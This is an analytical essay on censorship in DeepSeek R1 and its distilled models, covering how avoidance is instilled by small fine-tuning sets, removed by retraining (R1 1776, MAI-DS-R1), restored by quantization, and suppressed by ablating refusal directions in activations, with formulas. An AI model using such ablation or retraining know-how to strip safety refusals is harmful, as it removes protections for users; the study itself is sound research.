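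A line break at the end of the prompt is the most likely explanation for most of the conflict. After the marker that opens the reasoning trace, a student normally writes either a single line break and then its reasoning, or a double line break and then immediately the marker that closes the trace. Cyberey and Evans ended their prompts at the opening marker, so the student could do either. To force a trace, DeepSeek recommends supplying the marker and a single line break together, which makes it much harder for the model to skip its reasoning. Software for running models can add this text automatically, so researchers may follow the recommendation without intending to.

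Naseh and colleagues don't say whether they supplied the line break when they tested the distilled models. If they did, it would have pushed those models to reason on nearly every prompt, and R1 itself answered nearly all of the same prompts once it reasoned first.

Data from Cyberey and Evans fit this explanation. Nearly all refusals of sensitive prompts occurred when the reasoning was skipped. The published figures imply that when the distilled models did write a reasoning trace for a sensitive prompt, they refused only about 0.3, 4 and 8 per cent of the time, from the smallest model to the largest, although these may have been the milder prompts.

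Naseh and colleagues also recorded a greeting inside the trace. A distilled model might well write one there if the set-up had opened a trace that the model would otherwise have left empty.

This explanation is still an inference. A few empty traces occurred in the tests by Naseh and colleagues, so their set-up did not prevent them entirely. Running the same distilled models on the 10,030 prompts with and without the line break would show whether the explanation is correct.

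Some of the Qwen students' avoidance might also come from Alibaba's starting models, which may have picked up official positions in pretraining. None of these studies tested those models on the same prompts. But Qwen2.5 models did not write reasoning traces in DeepSeek's format, so the students must have learned from DeepSeek's examples to leave the traces empty. The Llama student also uses the same words as R1 to refuse topics that the original Llama discusses. DeepSeek's examples therefore very probably passed on at least part of the avoidance, although the avoidance seems to have little effect once a student starts to reason.

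### What the students reveal about R1's training

The students' low avoidance rates on the 10,030 prompts suggested in the previous section that R1 acquired much of its avoidance in its final stage of training, which the students never went through. If the set-up caused those low rates, they don't support this conclusion. The students still skip their reasoning on political prompts, so the 804,745 examples probably taught them to.

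Stock political answers from V3's training data may have entered the set without any reasoning, like the replies to simple prompts such as "hello". The students would then have learned to answer questions about Taiwan without reasoning. This is a guess about data that DeepSeek hasn't released, but it fits the students' behaviour better than the idea that the safety scoring led R1 to leave its reasoning traces empty, since DeepSeek never applied that scoring to the students.

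The final stage did add some avoidance. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1 scored 66.9 per cent on Chinese SimpleQA after the third stage and 63.7 per cent after the final one, a drop that fits DeepSeek's remark about refusals.

### Adding avoidance on purpose

Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how many political examples the set contained, but a small number can be enough to pass on the avoidance. Naseh and colleagues added up to 30 prompts about Taiwan, with R1's approved answers, to an existing set of 1,000 reasoning examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the mixture. They then tested it on 200 other Taiwan prompts that R1 avoids.

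| Taiwan examples added | Held-out Taiwan prompts avoided |
|---|---|
| 10, chosen at random | 82.0% |
| 10, chosen to cover different subtopics | 84.5% |
| 10, each with the same one-line refusal | 98.5% |
| 30, chosen at random | 95.5% |

Ten identical refusals worked better than 30 varied answers, perhaps because a fixed sentence is easier to learn.

As the researchers added more examples, the model also avoided more prompts on sensitive Chinese topics other than Taiwan, and it more often answered biology, chemistry and physics questions without reasoning first. Those science answers were not necessarily wrong, but the model had learned to leave its reasoning trace empty as a general habit.

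Adding 30 Taiwan examples to the 1,000 reasoning examples barely changed the model's benchmark scores. It solved six of 30 problems from a mathematics competition instead of five, and scored 43.4 per cent instead of 41.9 on a test of graduate-level science. On a second mathematics test it scored 81.2 per cent instead of 84.6. Every version with added examples did slightly worse on that test, but a developer who looked only at such scores would have little reason to suspect political training.

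The experiment covers one topic and one starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This is a chat model from a Chinese company, so the examples may have strengthened an existing tendency to avoid the topic. Repeating the experiment with a Llama model would show how much of the effect depends on that tendency. Even so, if ten examples can instil avoidance in a small model, removing it with a few thousand would not show that it was shallow.

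### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A developer could try to keep the avoidance from passing to the distilled models by deleting every political example before distillation. That might not be enough, because research on subliminal learning has found that a student model can pick up a teacher's trait from data that never mentions it.

Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025. In their basic experiment, they instructed a teacher model to love cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed outputs that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. When asked, the student then named cats as its favourite animal more often than before. They didn't find the effect when the teacher and student came from different starting models.

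Later work suggests how a teacher model's trait passes to its student. A teacher that favours cats also picks slightly different digits than it otherwise would, and training a student on those digits can shift its other preferences if the two models share the same base parameters. Schrodi and colleagues found that the effect disappears when training ignores the digits on which the teacher and student would have differed.

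The effect also depends on how the developer trains the student. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters fixed and learns a small correction to them. The size of the correction depends on a setting called the rank. The trait passed best at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the parameters. They found the effect in Qwen and Gemma models, but not in Llama 3.1.

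Even where the trait did pass, it was fragile. In one test, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers about favourite animals before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, it did so in 50.4 per cent of answers when the test began with the same standard instructions as the training data, but in only 12.9 per cent when there were no instructions. Nief and colleagues could not examine the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues had reliably found the effect, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes them.

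DeepSeek's distilled models don't meet the conditions for subliminal learning. They started from Qwen and Llama, while their teacher, R1, started from DeepSeek-V3's pretrained model, and the distillation settings in *DeepSeek-R1* include no LoRA rank. The mathematics and programming examples are therefore unlikely to have passed on the avoidance, and the most plausible source is political questions among the 177,812 general examples. Distilling R1 again without those questions would test this. Hidden transfer is a greater risk when a student and its teacher start from the same model, although political avoidance that comes from training may not spread in the same way as a preference for wolves that comes from an instruction.

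## R1 1776 and removal by further training

In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek released R1, the American AI search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of R1 fine-tuned to answer the political questions that the original avoids. At full precision, R1 1776 almost never avoided them. But when researchers stored a smaller version of R1 1776 with fewer bits per parameter, a routine way to save memory, it refused to discuss Tiananmen, using the same words as R1.

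### How Perplexity retrained R1

Perplexity had human experts list about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors. It then built a classifier that recognises text about those topics in several languages, and used it to pick out questions from its own users. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* quotes the company as saying it took only questions from users who had agreed to this and removed any that contained personal information. That left 40,000 prompts.

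*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Perplexity next paired each prompt with a factual answer and a reasoning trace in R1's usual style, then fine-tuned R1 on the pairs. The traces probably mattered a good deal, since R1's avoidance usually begins with an empty trace. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, finding accurate, well-reasoned answers was one of the hardest parts of the work, and Perplexity has not disclosed its sources for them. Outsiders therefore can't check how many of the 40,000 answers were right.

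eWeek describes one change in behaviour. When asked how Taiwan's independence might affect the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia, R1 restated China's claim to Taiwan and made no financial prediction. R1 1776 gave a financial analysis that included possible Chinese retaliation against American firms.

To test the model, Perplexity assembled more than 1,000 questions in several languages. Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the page that accompanies the download, explains that human annotators and language models judged whether each reply was evasive or overly sanitised, so the test covered approved answers as well as refusals. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* gives the results:

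| Model | Sensitive questions avoided |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | About 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 5% |
| o3-mini | About 1% |
| GPT-4o | 0% |
| R1 1776 | 0% |

V3's score is much higher than the 13 per cent that Naseh and colleagues measured on prompts they had chosen because R1 avoided them. Perplexity's judges may have used a broader definition, but the result suggests that V3 already had much of the avoidance that people noticed in R1.

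The retraining barely changed R1's scores on four standard tests of knowledge, reading and mathematics. The largest difference was on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, where R1 1776 scored 79.8 per cent and R1 80.96 per cent. The competition has 30 problems, so the gap amounts to less than one problem.

It is hard to say whether 40,000 examples is a lot for removing the avoidance. Political questions were probably a small part of the general examples in DeepSeek's third stage of post-training, so Perplexity may well have used more political examples than DeepSeek did in that stage. Perplexity may also have used many more than it needed, but it published no results for smaller sets.

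### Willingness without accuracy

Naseh and colleagues checked Perplexity's claim by sending their 10,030 prompts to R1 1776 through the company's API. They found no refusals and no approved answers. The original R1 still avoided 2.14 per cent of the prompts when they made it reason first. Their test is better evidence than Perplexity's own, because its topics came from the China Digital Times archive rather than the list Perplexity had used for training.

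To compare the accuracy of the two models, the researchers then sampled 600 prompts, 200 each from Twitter, Reddit and GPT-4o. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, judged whether R1 1776 or R1, when made to reason, gave the more accurate answer to each prompt. GPT-4.1 chose R1's answer in 58.17 per cent of cases, and o3 chose it in 62.5 per cent. With 600 comparisons, chance would seldom move the result more than four points from an even split.

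The judges had to pick one answer each time, so these figures don't measure how often either model was wrong. Both judges come from the same company and may make the same mistakes. But R1 1776 made some clear errors, such as describing the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08. GPT-4.1 marked both claims as false, and R1's own answer about him contained neither.

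R1 1776 started with R1's parameters, and so with the correct facts about Qin. The retraining may have overwritten some of those facts, or it may have taught the model a general pattern of saying that dissidents took part in the most famous events. Both errors about Qin fit that pattern, but a single example can't establish it.

A false biography can be worse for the user than a refusal, because a refusal makes it obvious that the user must look elsewhere. Perplexity's test measured evasion, so a frank but invented answer could pass, and a fall in the avoidance rate is poor evidence about how much a model knows. R1 avoided every one of these prompts without the forced trace, but with it gave more accurate answers than R1 1776.

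Naseh and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 judge whether R1's or R1 1776's answers were closer to those of o3-mini-high, a model they treated as relatively unbiased. It chose R1's in 69.83 per cent of cases. They take this to suggest that R1 1776 may still be biased, but it is weak evidence. One American company's model is not a neutral standard on Chinese politics, and two answers can differ because one contains more mistakes rather than more bias.

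### Microsoft's retrained version

Microsoft released its own retrained R1, MAI-DS-R1, which GitHub (2025) made generally available on its model service on 17 April 2025. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* reports that the company used about 350,000 examples in several languages on topics with reported biases, almost nine times as many as Perplexity used. The company added 110,000 safety examples from the training data of Tülu 3, the open model used to check the crawling method.

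Microsoft used R1 itself to write the reasoning and answers for both sets, but doesn't explain how it got frank answers from a model that usually avoids these topics. If the answers were frank and accurate, R1 had already learned the facts, and the retraining mainly had to get it to state them.

Microsoft compared the three models on 3,300 prompts about blocked topics in 11 languages. It also tested them on 320 requests from HarmBench, the set of mostly harmful requests that DeepSeek had used to test R1, and on a range of general benchmarks.

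| | R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked-topic prompts answered | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Answer satisfaction (0 to 4) | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |
| HarmBench requests that succeeded | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |
| School mathematics in Chinese | 88.0% | 79.6% | 90.0% |
| School mathematics in English | 97.2% | 96.8% | 97.6% |

The summary on Microsoft's page says that its model "blocked 99.3% of samples", but the table on the same page shows that the model answered 99.3% of them.

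R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1 replied to almost exactly the same share of blocked-topic prompts, but R1 1776 scored much lower for satisfaction. This score measures whether a reply answers the question, so R1 1776 seems to have replied more often without answering it. The score doesn't measure accuracy, and Microsoft designed the test for its own model, perhaps with topics close to those in that model's training data.

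The table also shows that R1 1776 solved 21 fewer of the 250 mathematics problems in Chinese than R1, a loss that didn't appear in Perplexity's published benchmarks. Its score in English hardly changed. Retraining on political questions had apparently damaged an unrelated ability in Chinese. MAI-DS-R1 had no such loss, so making R1 answer such questions doesn't inevitably cause this damage.

On HarmBench, R1 1776 complied with about 13 more of the 320 requests than R1 did, a difference that could be due to chance. Perplexity therefore seems to have removed most of the political avoidance without removing much of R1's caution about harmful requests. MAI-DS-R1 complied with less than half as many requests as R1, most likely because safety examples were added to its training data.

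### Refusals that return at 8 bits

Perplexity published R1 1776 with 16 bits per parameter. Many companies quantize models, reducing them to 8 or 4 bits per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits and 70 at 8 bits, so the 8-bit version needs fewer chips and costs less to run. Developers generally expect a quantized model to behave almost the same as the original.

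Perplexity also released a 70-billion-parameter version based on Llama. Perplexity's *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B* reports an avoidance score of 0.2 for this version, compared with 80.53 for DeepSeek's own distilled model of the same size, and nearly identical scores for the two models on five standard benchmarks. The 80.53 score is further evidence that DeepSeek's distilled models avoid many political questions, despite the very low rates that Naseh and colleagues measured.

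In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, researchers ran their crawler on Perplexity's 70-billion-parameter model. At 8-bit precision, the model refused ten of the 12 categories of Chinese political topics in their comparison, including human rights, the Chinese political system, and Taiwan, Hong Kong, Tibet and Xinjiang. It answered requests about protests and subversive content. At 16-bit precision, it refused none of the ten.

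The researchers print two replies to a request to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989. The 16-bit model wrote a reasoning trace, then described pro-democracy demonstrations led mainly by students, intellectuals and workers. The 8-bit model left its trace empty and began, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question."

Perplexity's API gave similar refusals. An engineer at the company confirmed that the API had been running the quantized version, although Perplexity had tested the 16-bit version during development. The company had fixed this by 8 April 2025. Naseh and colleagues found no avoidance through the API, but they don't say when they ran their prompts, so this may have been after the fix.

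The crawler's results establish that the avoidance returned across many subjects, but not how often Perplexity's customers met it.

### What rounding does to a retrained model

Quantization rounds each parameter to the nearest of a limited set of values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give the standard rule for a group of parameters stored with N bits each:

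step = largest absolute value in the group ÷ 2^(N − 1)

rounded value = step × (parameter ÷ step, rounded to the nearest whole number)

Suppose the largest value in a group is 1.28. Quantizing to 8 bits then rounds each value to the nearest multiple of 1.28 ÷ 128 = 0.01. If retraining moves a parameter from 0.500 to 0.503, both values round to 0.50 and the change is lost. If this happened to every parameter, the retrained model would, once quantized, be identical to a quantized copy of the original model and would have the same refusals.

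But rounding makes some small changes larger. The boundary between 0.50 and 0.51 lies at 0.505, so a parameter that retraining moves from 0.504 to 0.507 rounds to 0.51 instead of 0.50, and a change of 0.003 becomes a change of 0.010. If the original values are spread evenly between the boundaries, about 30 per cent of the parameters that move by 0.003 will cross one. The average change after rounding is then 0.30 × 0.010 = 0.003, the same as before, so rounding adds noise to the retraining but doesn't cancel it.

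With 4 bits, the step in this example is 1.28 ÷ 8 = 0.16. Fewer than 2 per cent of the parameters now cross a boundary, but each one that does moves by 0.16, so the average change is still 0.003. Nearly all the other changes disappear. The random variation around that average (its standard deviation) is about seven times the intended change, compared with one and a half times at 8 bits.

Both mechanisms come up in a forum discussion, *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*. The original poster suggests that the model had learned a brittle way of not refusing, which small numerical errors broke. One commenter proposes that the retraining changed the parameters by less than the rounding step, so quantization undid it. Another points out that DeepSeek trained R1 in an 8-bit format, which might make it easier for the model to return to its original behaviour.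 That can't directly explain the result for the 70-billion-parameter model, because its parameters came from Llama.

Cancellation is a less plausible explanation for the 8-bit result than it would be for a 4-bit one. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) argues that 8-bit steps are often fine enough to preserve small changes, whereas 4-bit steps, about 16 times as large, tend to hide them. However, Perplexity has not said how far its retraining moved the parameters, though anyone could measure this by downloading both models and subtracting one's parameters from the other's.

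To help separate the two explanations, researchers could add random noise to the 16-bit model, with the noise about as large as the 8-bit rounding errors. If the refusals returned, the retrained behaviour would be brittle whether or not rounding also cancels part of the training.

### Evidence from unlearning

Researchers have studied the same problem more thoroughly in unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget particular text or facts. Perplexity wanted R1 to disclose facts rather than forget them, but in both cases a developer makes limited changes to a trained model to suppress something it used to do.

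Zhang and colleagues tested methods that make a model forget news articles or the Harry Potter novels while preserving its other abilities. At full precision, the models retained on average 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, but after 4-bit quantization they retained 83 per cent. The researchers attribute this to how little unlearning changes the parameters. To protect a model's other abilities, unlearning typically uses a learning rate (which controls how far each training step moves the parameters) of 0.00001 or less, while the developers of large models often use 0.0001 or more.

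Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, found a smaller but still large effect. On news articles, the share of knowledge retained rose from about 13 per cent to 54 per cent after 4-bit quantization. They explain it by the shape of the solution that training finds. For a single parameter, their approximation is:

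added loss ≈ slope × shift + ½ × curvature × shift²

Loss here measures how badly the model meets the goal of forgetting, and the shift is the rounding error. When training settles at a low point, the slope is close to zero, so the effect of rounding depends mostly on the curvature. If the curvature is 100 times as large, the same rounding error raises the loss 100 times as much. When the researchers moved the unlearned model's parameters in random directions, its loss rose much more steeply on the forgotten material than on the material it was meant to keep. Forgetting worked only within a narrow range of parameter values, and rounding could push the model out of it.

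Their own results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. With one of the methods they tested, 4-bit quantization raised the score for forgotten knowledge from 27.1 to 50.9, but it also raised the score for knowledge the model was meant to keep, from 23.1 to 45.8. A partial return to the original model would improve both scores, which random errors would not normally do, so the 4-bit result points to cancellation. At 8 bits, more of the small changes survive, so brittleness is the more likely explanation.

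Newer unlearning methods withstand quantization better. Wang and colleagues simulate the rounding of the most sensitive parameters during training and change only the layers that matter most for forgetting. Combined with the method just described, this lowered the 4-bit score for forgotten knowledge from 50.9 to 33.0. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that its model's score for knowledge of the news articles rose from about 19 to 29 after 4-bit quantization. A model trained without those articles scored 35, so the rise doesn't indicate that the knowledge returned. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery at either 8 or 4 bits, including on a test of hazardous knowledge.

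### Erased or covered

Perplexity's retraining of the 70-billion-parameter model suppressed the avoidance without removing it. The retraining made a frank answer more likely than a refusal at 16 bits. Rounding the parameters to 8 bits adds no information about Tiananmen or about how DeepSeek's models phrase a refusal, so when the 8-bit model gave the old refusal, the wording must have come from what remained in its parameters. This is true whether rounding cancelled the training or disrupted it.

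The same rounding did not remove DeepSeek's training. The original Llama model refuses none of these political categories, so the quantized model would have answered if rounding had undone all the fine-tuning. Instead, it returned to refusing, as DeepSeek's version does. DeepSeek trained that version on about 800,000 examples, which probably moved the parameters much further than Perplexity's retraining did. Whether a behaviour survives rounding may therefore depend more on the amount and order of training than on whether the behaviour is a refusal or a frank answer.

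Refusals in DeepSeek's distilled models usually follow an empty trace, so a small rounding error just after the trace opens could bring back the whole refusal even if most of what Perplexity taught the model survived. Making the 8-bit model begin a trace, as Naseh and colleagues did with R1, would test this. If it then answered frankly, the retraining would have been weak mainly at the point where the model starts to reason.

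Other uncensoring fine-tunes may be less fragile. Microsoft used far more examples to train MAI-DS-R1 but published no results for a quantized version. The newer unlearning methods also suggest that developers can train changes to survive quantization if they plan for it.

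## Removing a direction from a model's activations

Perplexity and Microsoft removed R1's avoidance by changing its parameters. Researchers can also edit a model's computations while it runs, without changing its parameters. A language model processes text in a sequence of steps called layers, and at each layer it computes activations, which are long lists of numbers, one for each word or piece of a word. If the prompts a model refuses produce consistently different activations from the prompts it answers, editing those numbers might stop the refusals. The edit supplies no facts about history, so a model that then answers correctly must already have known them.

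In the most successful test on political questions, one Alibaba model's refusal rate fell from 92 to 24 per cent, and it still refused harmful requests. But the researchers didn't check whether its new answers were true, and a similar edit to another Alibaba model produced answers that substituted Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen.

### Finding a direction and removing it

Much of this research builds on a 2024 paper by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found, in each, one direction in the activations that controlled refusals. Removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

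Researchers usually find such a direction by running the model on two sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other:

direction = average activations on harmful prompts − average activations on harmless prompts

They then scale the result to a length of 1 and call it v. To measure how much of a list of activations h lies along v, they multiply the matching numbers and add up the products, which gives h·v. Ablation subtracts that part:

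h′ = h − a(h·v)v

The number a sets the strength of the removal. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Let h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8). Then h·v = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. With a = 1, h′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). Nothing is left along v, because h′·v = 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The part of h at right angles to v is unchanged.

If a is greater than 1, the formula reverses the part along v, because it multiplies that part by (1 − a), which is negative.

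| Strength a | h′ | Part along v |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | (2, 1) | 2 |
| 1 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| 2 | (−0.4, −2.2) | −2 |
| 8 | (−7.6, −11.8) | −14 |
| 20 | (−22, −31) | −38 |

A strength of 2 reverses the part along v without changing its size, and a strength of 20 reverses it and makes it 19 times as large. Some papers call all of these settings ablation, although only a strength of 1 removes the direction.

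Steering is a related edit that adds a chosen amount of v regardless of the existing activations. Cyberey and Evans combine the two edits. They first set the part along v to a neutral value, estimated from prompts that the model neither clearly refuses nor clearly answers, and then add or subtract a multiple of v. In eight ordinary chat models, the first step alone left the chance of refusing a harmful request at around 50 per cent, and the second raised or lowered it. This is another reason to distinguish removing a direction from reversing it.

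### Several refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later found that a single model can have several directions that control refusals, and also whole cones of them. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, they searched for these directions by trial and correction, as developers do when they train a model, instead of averaging activations. A cone is a set of directions that, mixed in any positive proportions, give another direction that controls refusals.

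Ablating the usual difference of averages lowered seven models' scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, by between 3.0 and 8.3 points. Ablating the directions from their own search lowered each score by less. An edit that stops refusals can therefore also make a model less accurate, so a false answer after ablation doesn't prove that the model never learned the right one.

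Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of prompt. Some prompts were harmful, while others lacked necessary information or asked for something the model can't do. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Cosines between the 11 directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to right angles. Even so, adding any of the 11 made the model refuse more prompts of every kind, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model phrased its refusals.

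Removing a direction can make two kinds of refusal look more distinct than adding it does. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for harmful requests, refusals of harmful requests collapsed, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the prompts that were incomplete or beyond their abilities.

A model's recognition that a request is harmful can also be separate from its refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. In their experiments, a model's activations could still mark a request as harmful after a cleverly worded prompt got the model to comply.

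### Why a perfect probe score proves nothing

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) is the most detailed study of these questions in Chinese models. Frank argues that political training leaves a model's knowledge in place and adds a learned policy for handling sensitive topics. The first step is to show that models distinguish sensitive topics internally. The usual tool for this is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations alone which of two groups a prompt belongs to.

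Frank trained probes on 24 prompts about six topics that the Chinese state restricts and 24 matched prompts on other topics. The probes sorted all 48 correctly at every layer tested in all nine models. This is weak evidence of a dedicated detector for political content, because probes that separated questions about food from technology, science from history, and geography from music also scored 100 per cent.

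The scores are perfect because each prompt gives the probes far more numbers than there are prompts to sort. A straight line can divide three points on a sheet of paper into any two groups, unless the points lie on one line. A flat boundary can do the same for 48 points in a space with thousands of dimensions, and each list of activations in Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, has 4,096 numbers. When Frank assigned the 48 prompts to the two groups at random, the probes still reached 100 per cent from the third layer onwards.

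For a better test, Frank trained each probe on five of the six topics and tested it on the sixth. For instance, a probe trained without any prompts about Tibet had to classify those prompts as sensitive. At each model's best layer, average accuracy ranged from 93.8 to 100 per cent across the eight models listed. In a similar test with random groups, accuracy was no better than chance.

These results show that the activations carry something that sensitive topics have in common, but not that political training put it there. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini scored 99.0 per cent, higher than DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model. A probe might also succeed by detecting only that a prompt concerns China, a simpler property than political sensitivity. The test sets were also tiny, with only two prompts each for Hong Kong and Covid-19.

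Probes could also identify political prompts from the activations of Yi-1.5-9B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, but the model refused none of them in English. Evidently, a model can recognise a sensitive topic without avoiding it.

### What ablation changed

To test whether the political direction affects behaviour, Frank ablated it in four models: Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek's distilled model, Phi-4-mini, and GLM-4-9B from the Chinese company Zhipu. Frank reports that this removed the censorship in all four and produced accurate answers in all but Qwen3-8B.

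Human raters labelled 96 answers from the comparison of several models, 32 for each condition. Frank gives percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Label | No change | Political direction ablated | Safety direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| Partly factual | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Evasive on Chinese politics | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Made up or off the subject | 5 | 4 | 2 |

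With the political direction ablated, accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 out of 32. With samples this small, two sets of answers from the same unaltered model would often differ by four or more. There was also little avoidance to remove, since the models evaded only six of the 32 prompts before ablation. The total of accurate and partly factual answers rose from 20 to 24 with the political direction ablated, and to 25 with the safety direction ablated, which Frank computed from harmful and harmless requests. So the table doesn't show that ablating the political direction had any special effect or made the models more truthful.

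Frank reports that ablating the political direction ended refusals altogether, but in two of the models, ablating an unrelated direction changed the number of refusals at least as much. The unrelated directions, ablated for comparison, were sentiment, formality and a random direction. Phi-4-mini initially refused only three of 48 prompts, and ablating one of the unrelated directions raised that to seven, though Frank describes this as a single prompt changing. DeepSeek's model initially refused two, and ablating an unrelated direction changed the number by two. There was much room for the political direction to have a larger effect than the others only in GLM-4-9B, which initially refused five, and in the two Qwen models that Frank also tested this way.

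Even in Qwen3-8B, the size of the effect depended on which prompts Frank used to compute the direction. The model refused every Tiananmen question before Frank removed a direction computed from Tiananmen prompts, and none afterwards. Removing a direction computed from prompts on eight political topics reduced refusals from 17 to only about 13 of 72 prompts. This conflicts with Frank's statement that political ablation eliminated refusals in every model.

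Frank had also used four of the eight Tiananmen prompts to choose the strength of the edit, and therefore repeated the test with separate prompts. The model had refused none of these before the edit, neither the two about Tiananmen nor the eight on other topics, so the second test can't show that ablation removes refusals, although Frank reports that they again disappeared. At two of the six layers, the edited model refused one prompt that it had previously answered.

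In a follow-up study, *How Alignment Routes* (2026), Frank gave Qwen3-8B 120 prompts from 15 political categories. The model refused nine, and eight of those were the Tiananmen prompts. As Frank steered more strongly against the political direction, the Tiananmen refusals fell steadily from 100 per cent to zero. This is good evidence that the direction influences refusals in Qwen3-8B, though almost all of those refusals were on one topic.

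### Pearl Harbor in place of Tiananmen

Qwen3-8B's answers after ablation were usually wrong. It described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, the brief period in the 1950s when Mao invited criticism of the Party. Of 96 labelled answers, only one was accurate, while about 37 described the wrong event, 19 gave the wrong date, 13 lost the topic and 18 were incoherent. Frank classes 72 per cent of the answers as invented and says they contain wrong events or dates, but those two labels cover only 59 per cent. The higher figure seems to include answers that lost the topic.

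Frank's explanation is that Qwen3-8B stores the instruction to avoid Tiananmen together with the facts about it, so removing one also removes the other. The other models supposedly store the two separately.

The strengths Frank used suggest another explanation. The 96 answers come from edits with the strength a set at 2, 5, 8, 12 or 20, all of which reverse the direction instead of removing it. Frank computed the direction by subtracting the average for the matched prompts from the average for the political ones, so it probably carries information about the subject as well as its sensitivity. Pushing the activations far the other way may have marked the prompt as being about something else. An answer about another famous event would then be unsurprising, even if the model's knowledge of Tiananmen was intact.

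Frank's other results fit this account fairly well. At a strength of 2, most refusals persisted, although the edit had already reversed the direction. They disappeared at 8, and the text became less coherent at 20. Ablating the safety direction in the same model produced no wrong events in 48 answers, so strong edits do not always produce them. But a direction computed from harmful and harmless requests would contain little information about Tiananmen, so reversing it probably would not change the subject of the answer.

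Under both explanations, this direction mixes the topic with the avoidance, but the explanations differ on whether the model itself mixes the two. Repeating the test at a = 1 and labelling the answers at each strength separately would help to decide between them. If wrong events appeared only at high strengths, that would be evidence about the edit more than about how Qwen3-8B stores what it knows.

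### Whether political and safety refusals are separate

If political avoidance and safety refusals used the same internal machinery, nobody could remove one without weakening the other. Frank compared the two directions in five models. These are the cosines for early, middle and late layers:

| Model | Layers 4–6 | Layers 15–18 | Layers 26–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.93 | 0.51 | −0.07 |
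| DeepSeek distilled, 7 billion | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −0.14 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

In four of the five models, the directions are nearly perpendicular to each other throughout. GLM-4-9B is the exception, but its result depends on the prompts. With 24 sensitive prompts on a few specific subjects, the cosine at layer 6 was 0.93. With 24 prompts on a wider range of subjects, it was 0.16, and the margin of error included zero.

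The estimated directions also depend on the number of prompts. Frank first estimated the safety direction from eight pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and found a cosine of 0.83 for Yi-1.5-9B, but with 120 pairs the cosine was 0.06. Frank now recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for the safety direction, but still uses only 24 for the political directions. When Frank recomputed GLM's political direction from random resamples of those prompts, its cosine with the original was only 0.55 to 0.80. For Qwen3-8B it was above 0.95, so that estimate is much more reliable.

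A cosine near zero is weaker evidence of separate refusal mechanisms than it may seem. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions will nearly always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero. Frank's directions also describe the prompts' subject matter rather than the model's response, because the sets contain both answered and refused prompts. A small cosine therefore shows that Chinese politics and harmful requests are different subjects, but both directions could still lead to the same refusal mechanism later in the model. Wollschläger and colleagues warn more generally that intervening on one direction can still affect another at right angles to it.

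Frank reports that ablating the safety direction in Qwen3-8B also removes political censorship, despite a cosine of about 0.05. The labelled answers support a weaker claim. After the ablation, the model still refused in about 17 of 48 answers and evaded the question in another 11, and none of the 48 was fully accurate. Since the model normally refuses every Tiananmen prompt, the ablation may still have greatly reduced the censorship, but it did not remove it.

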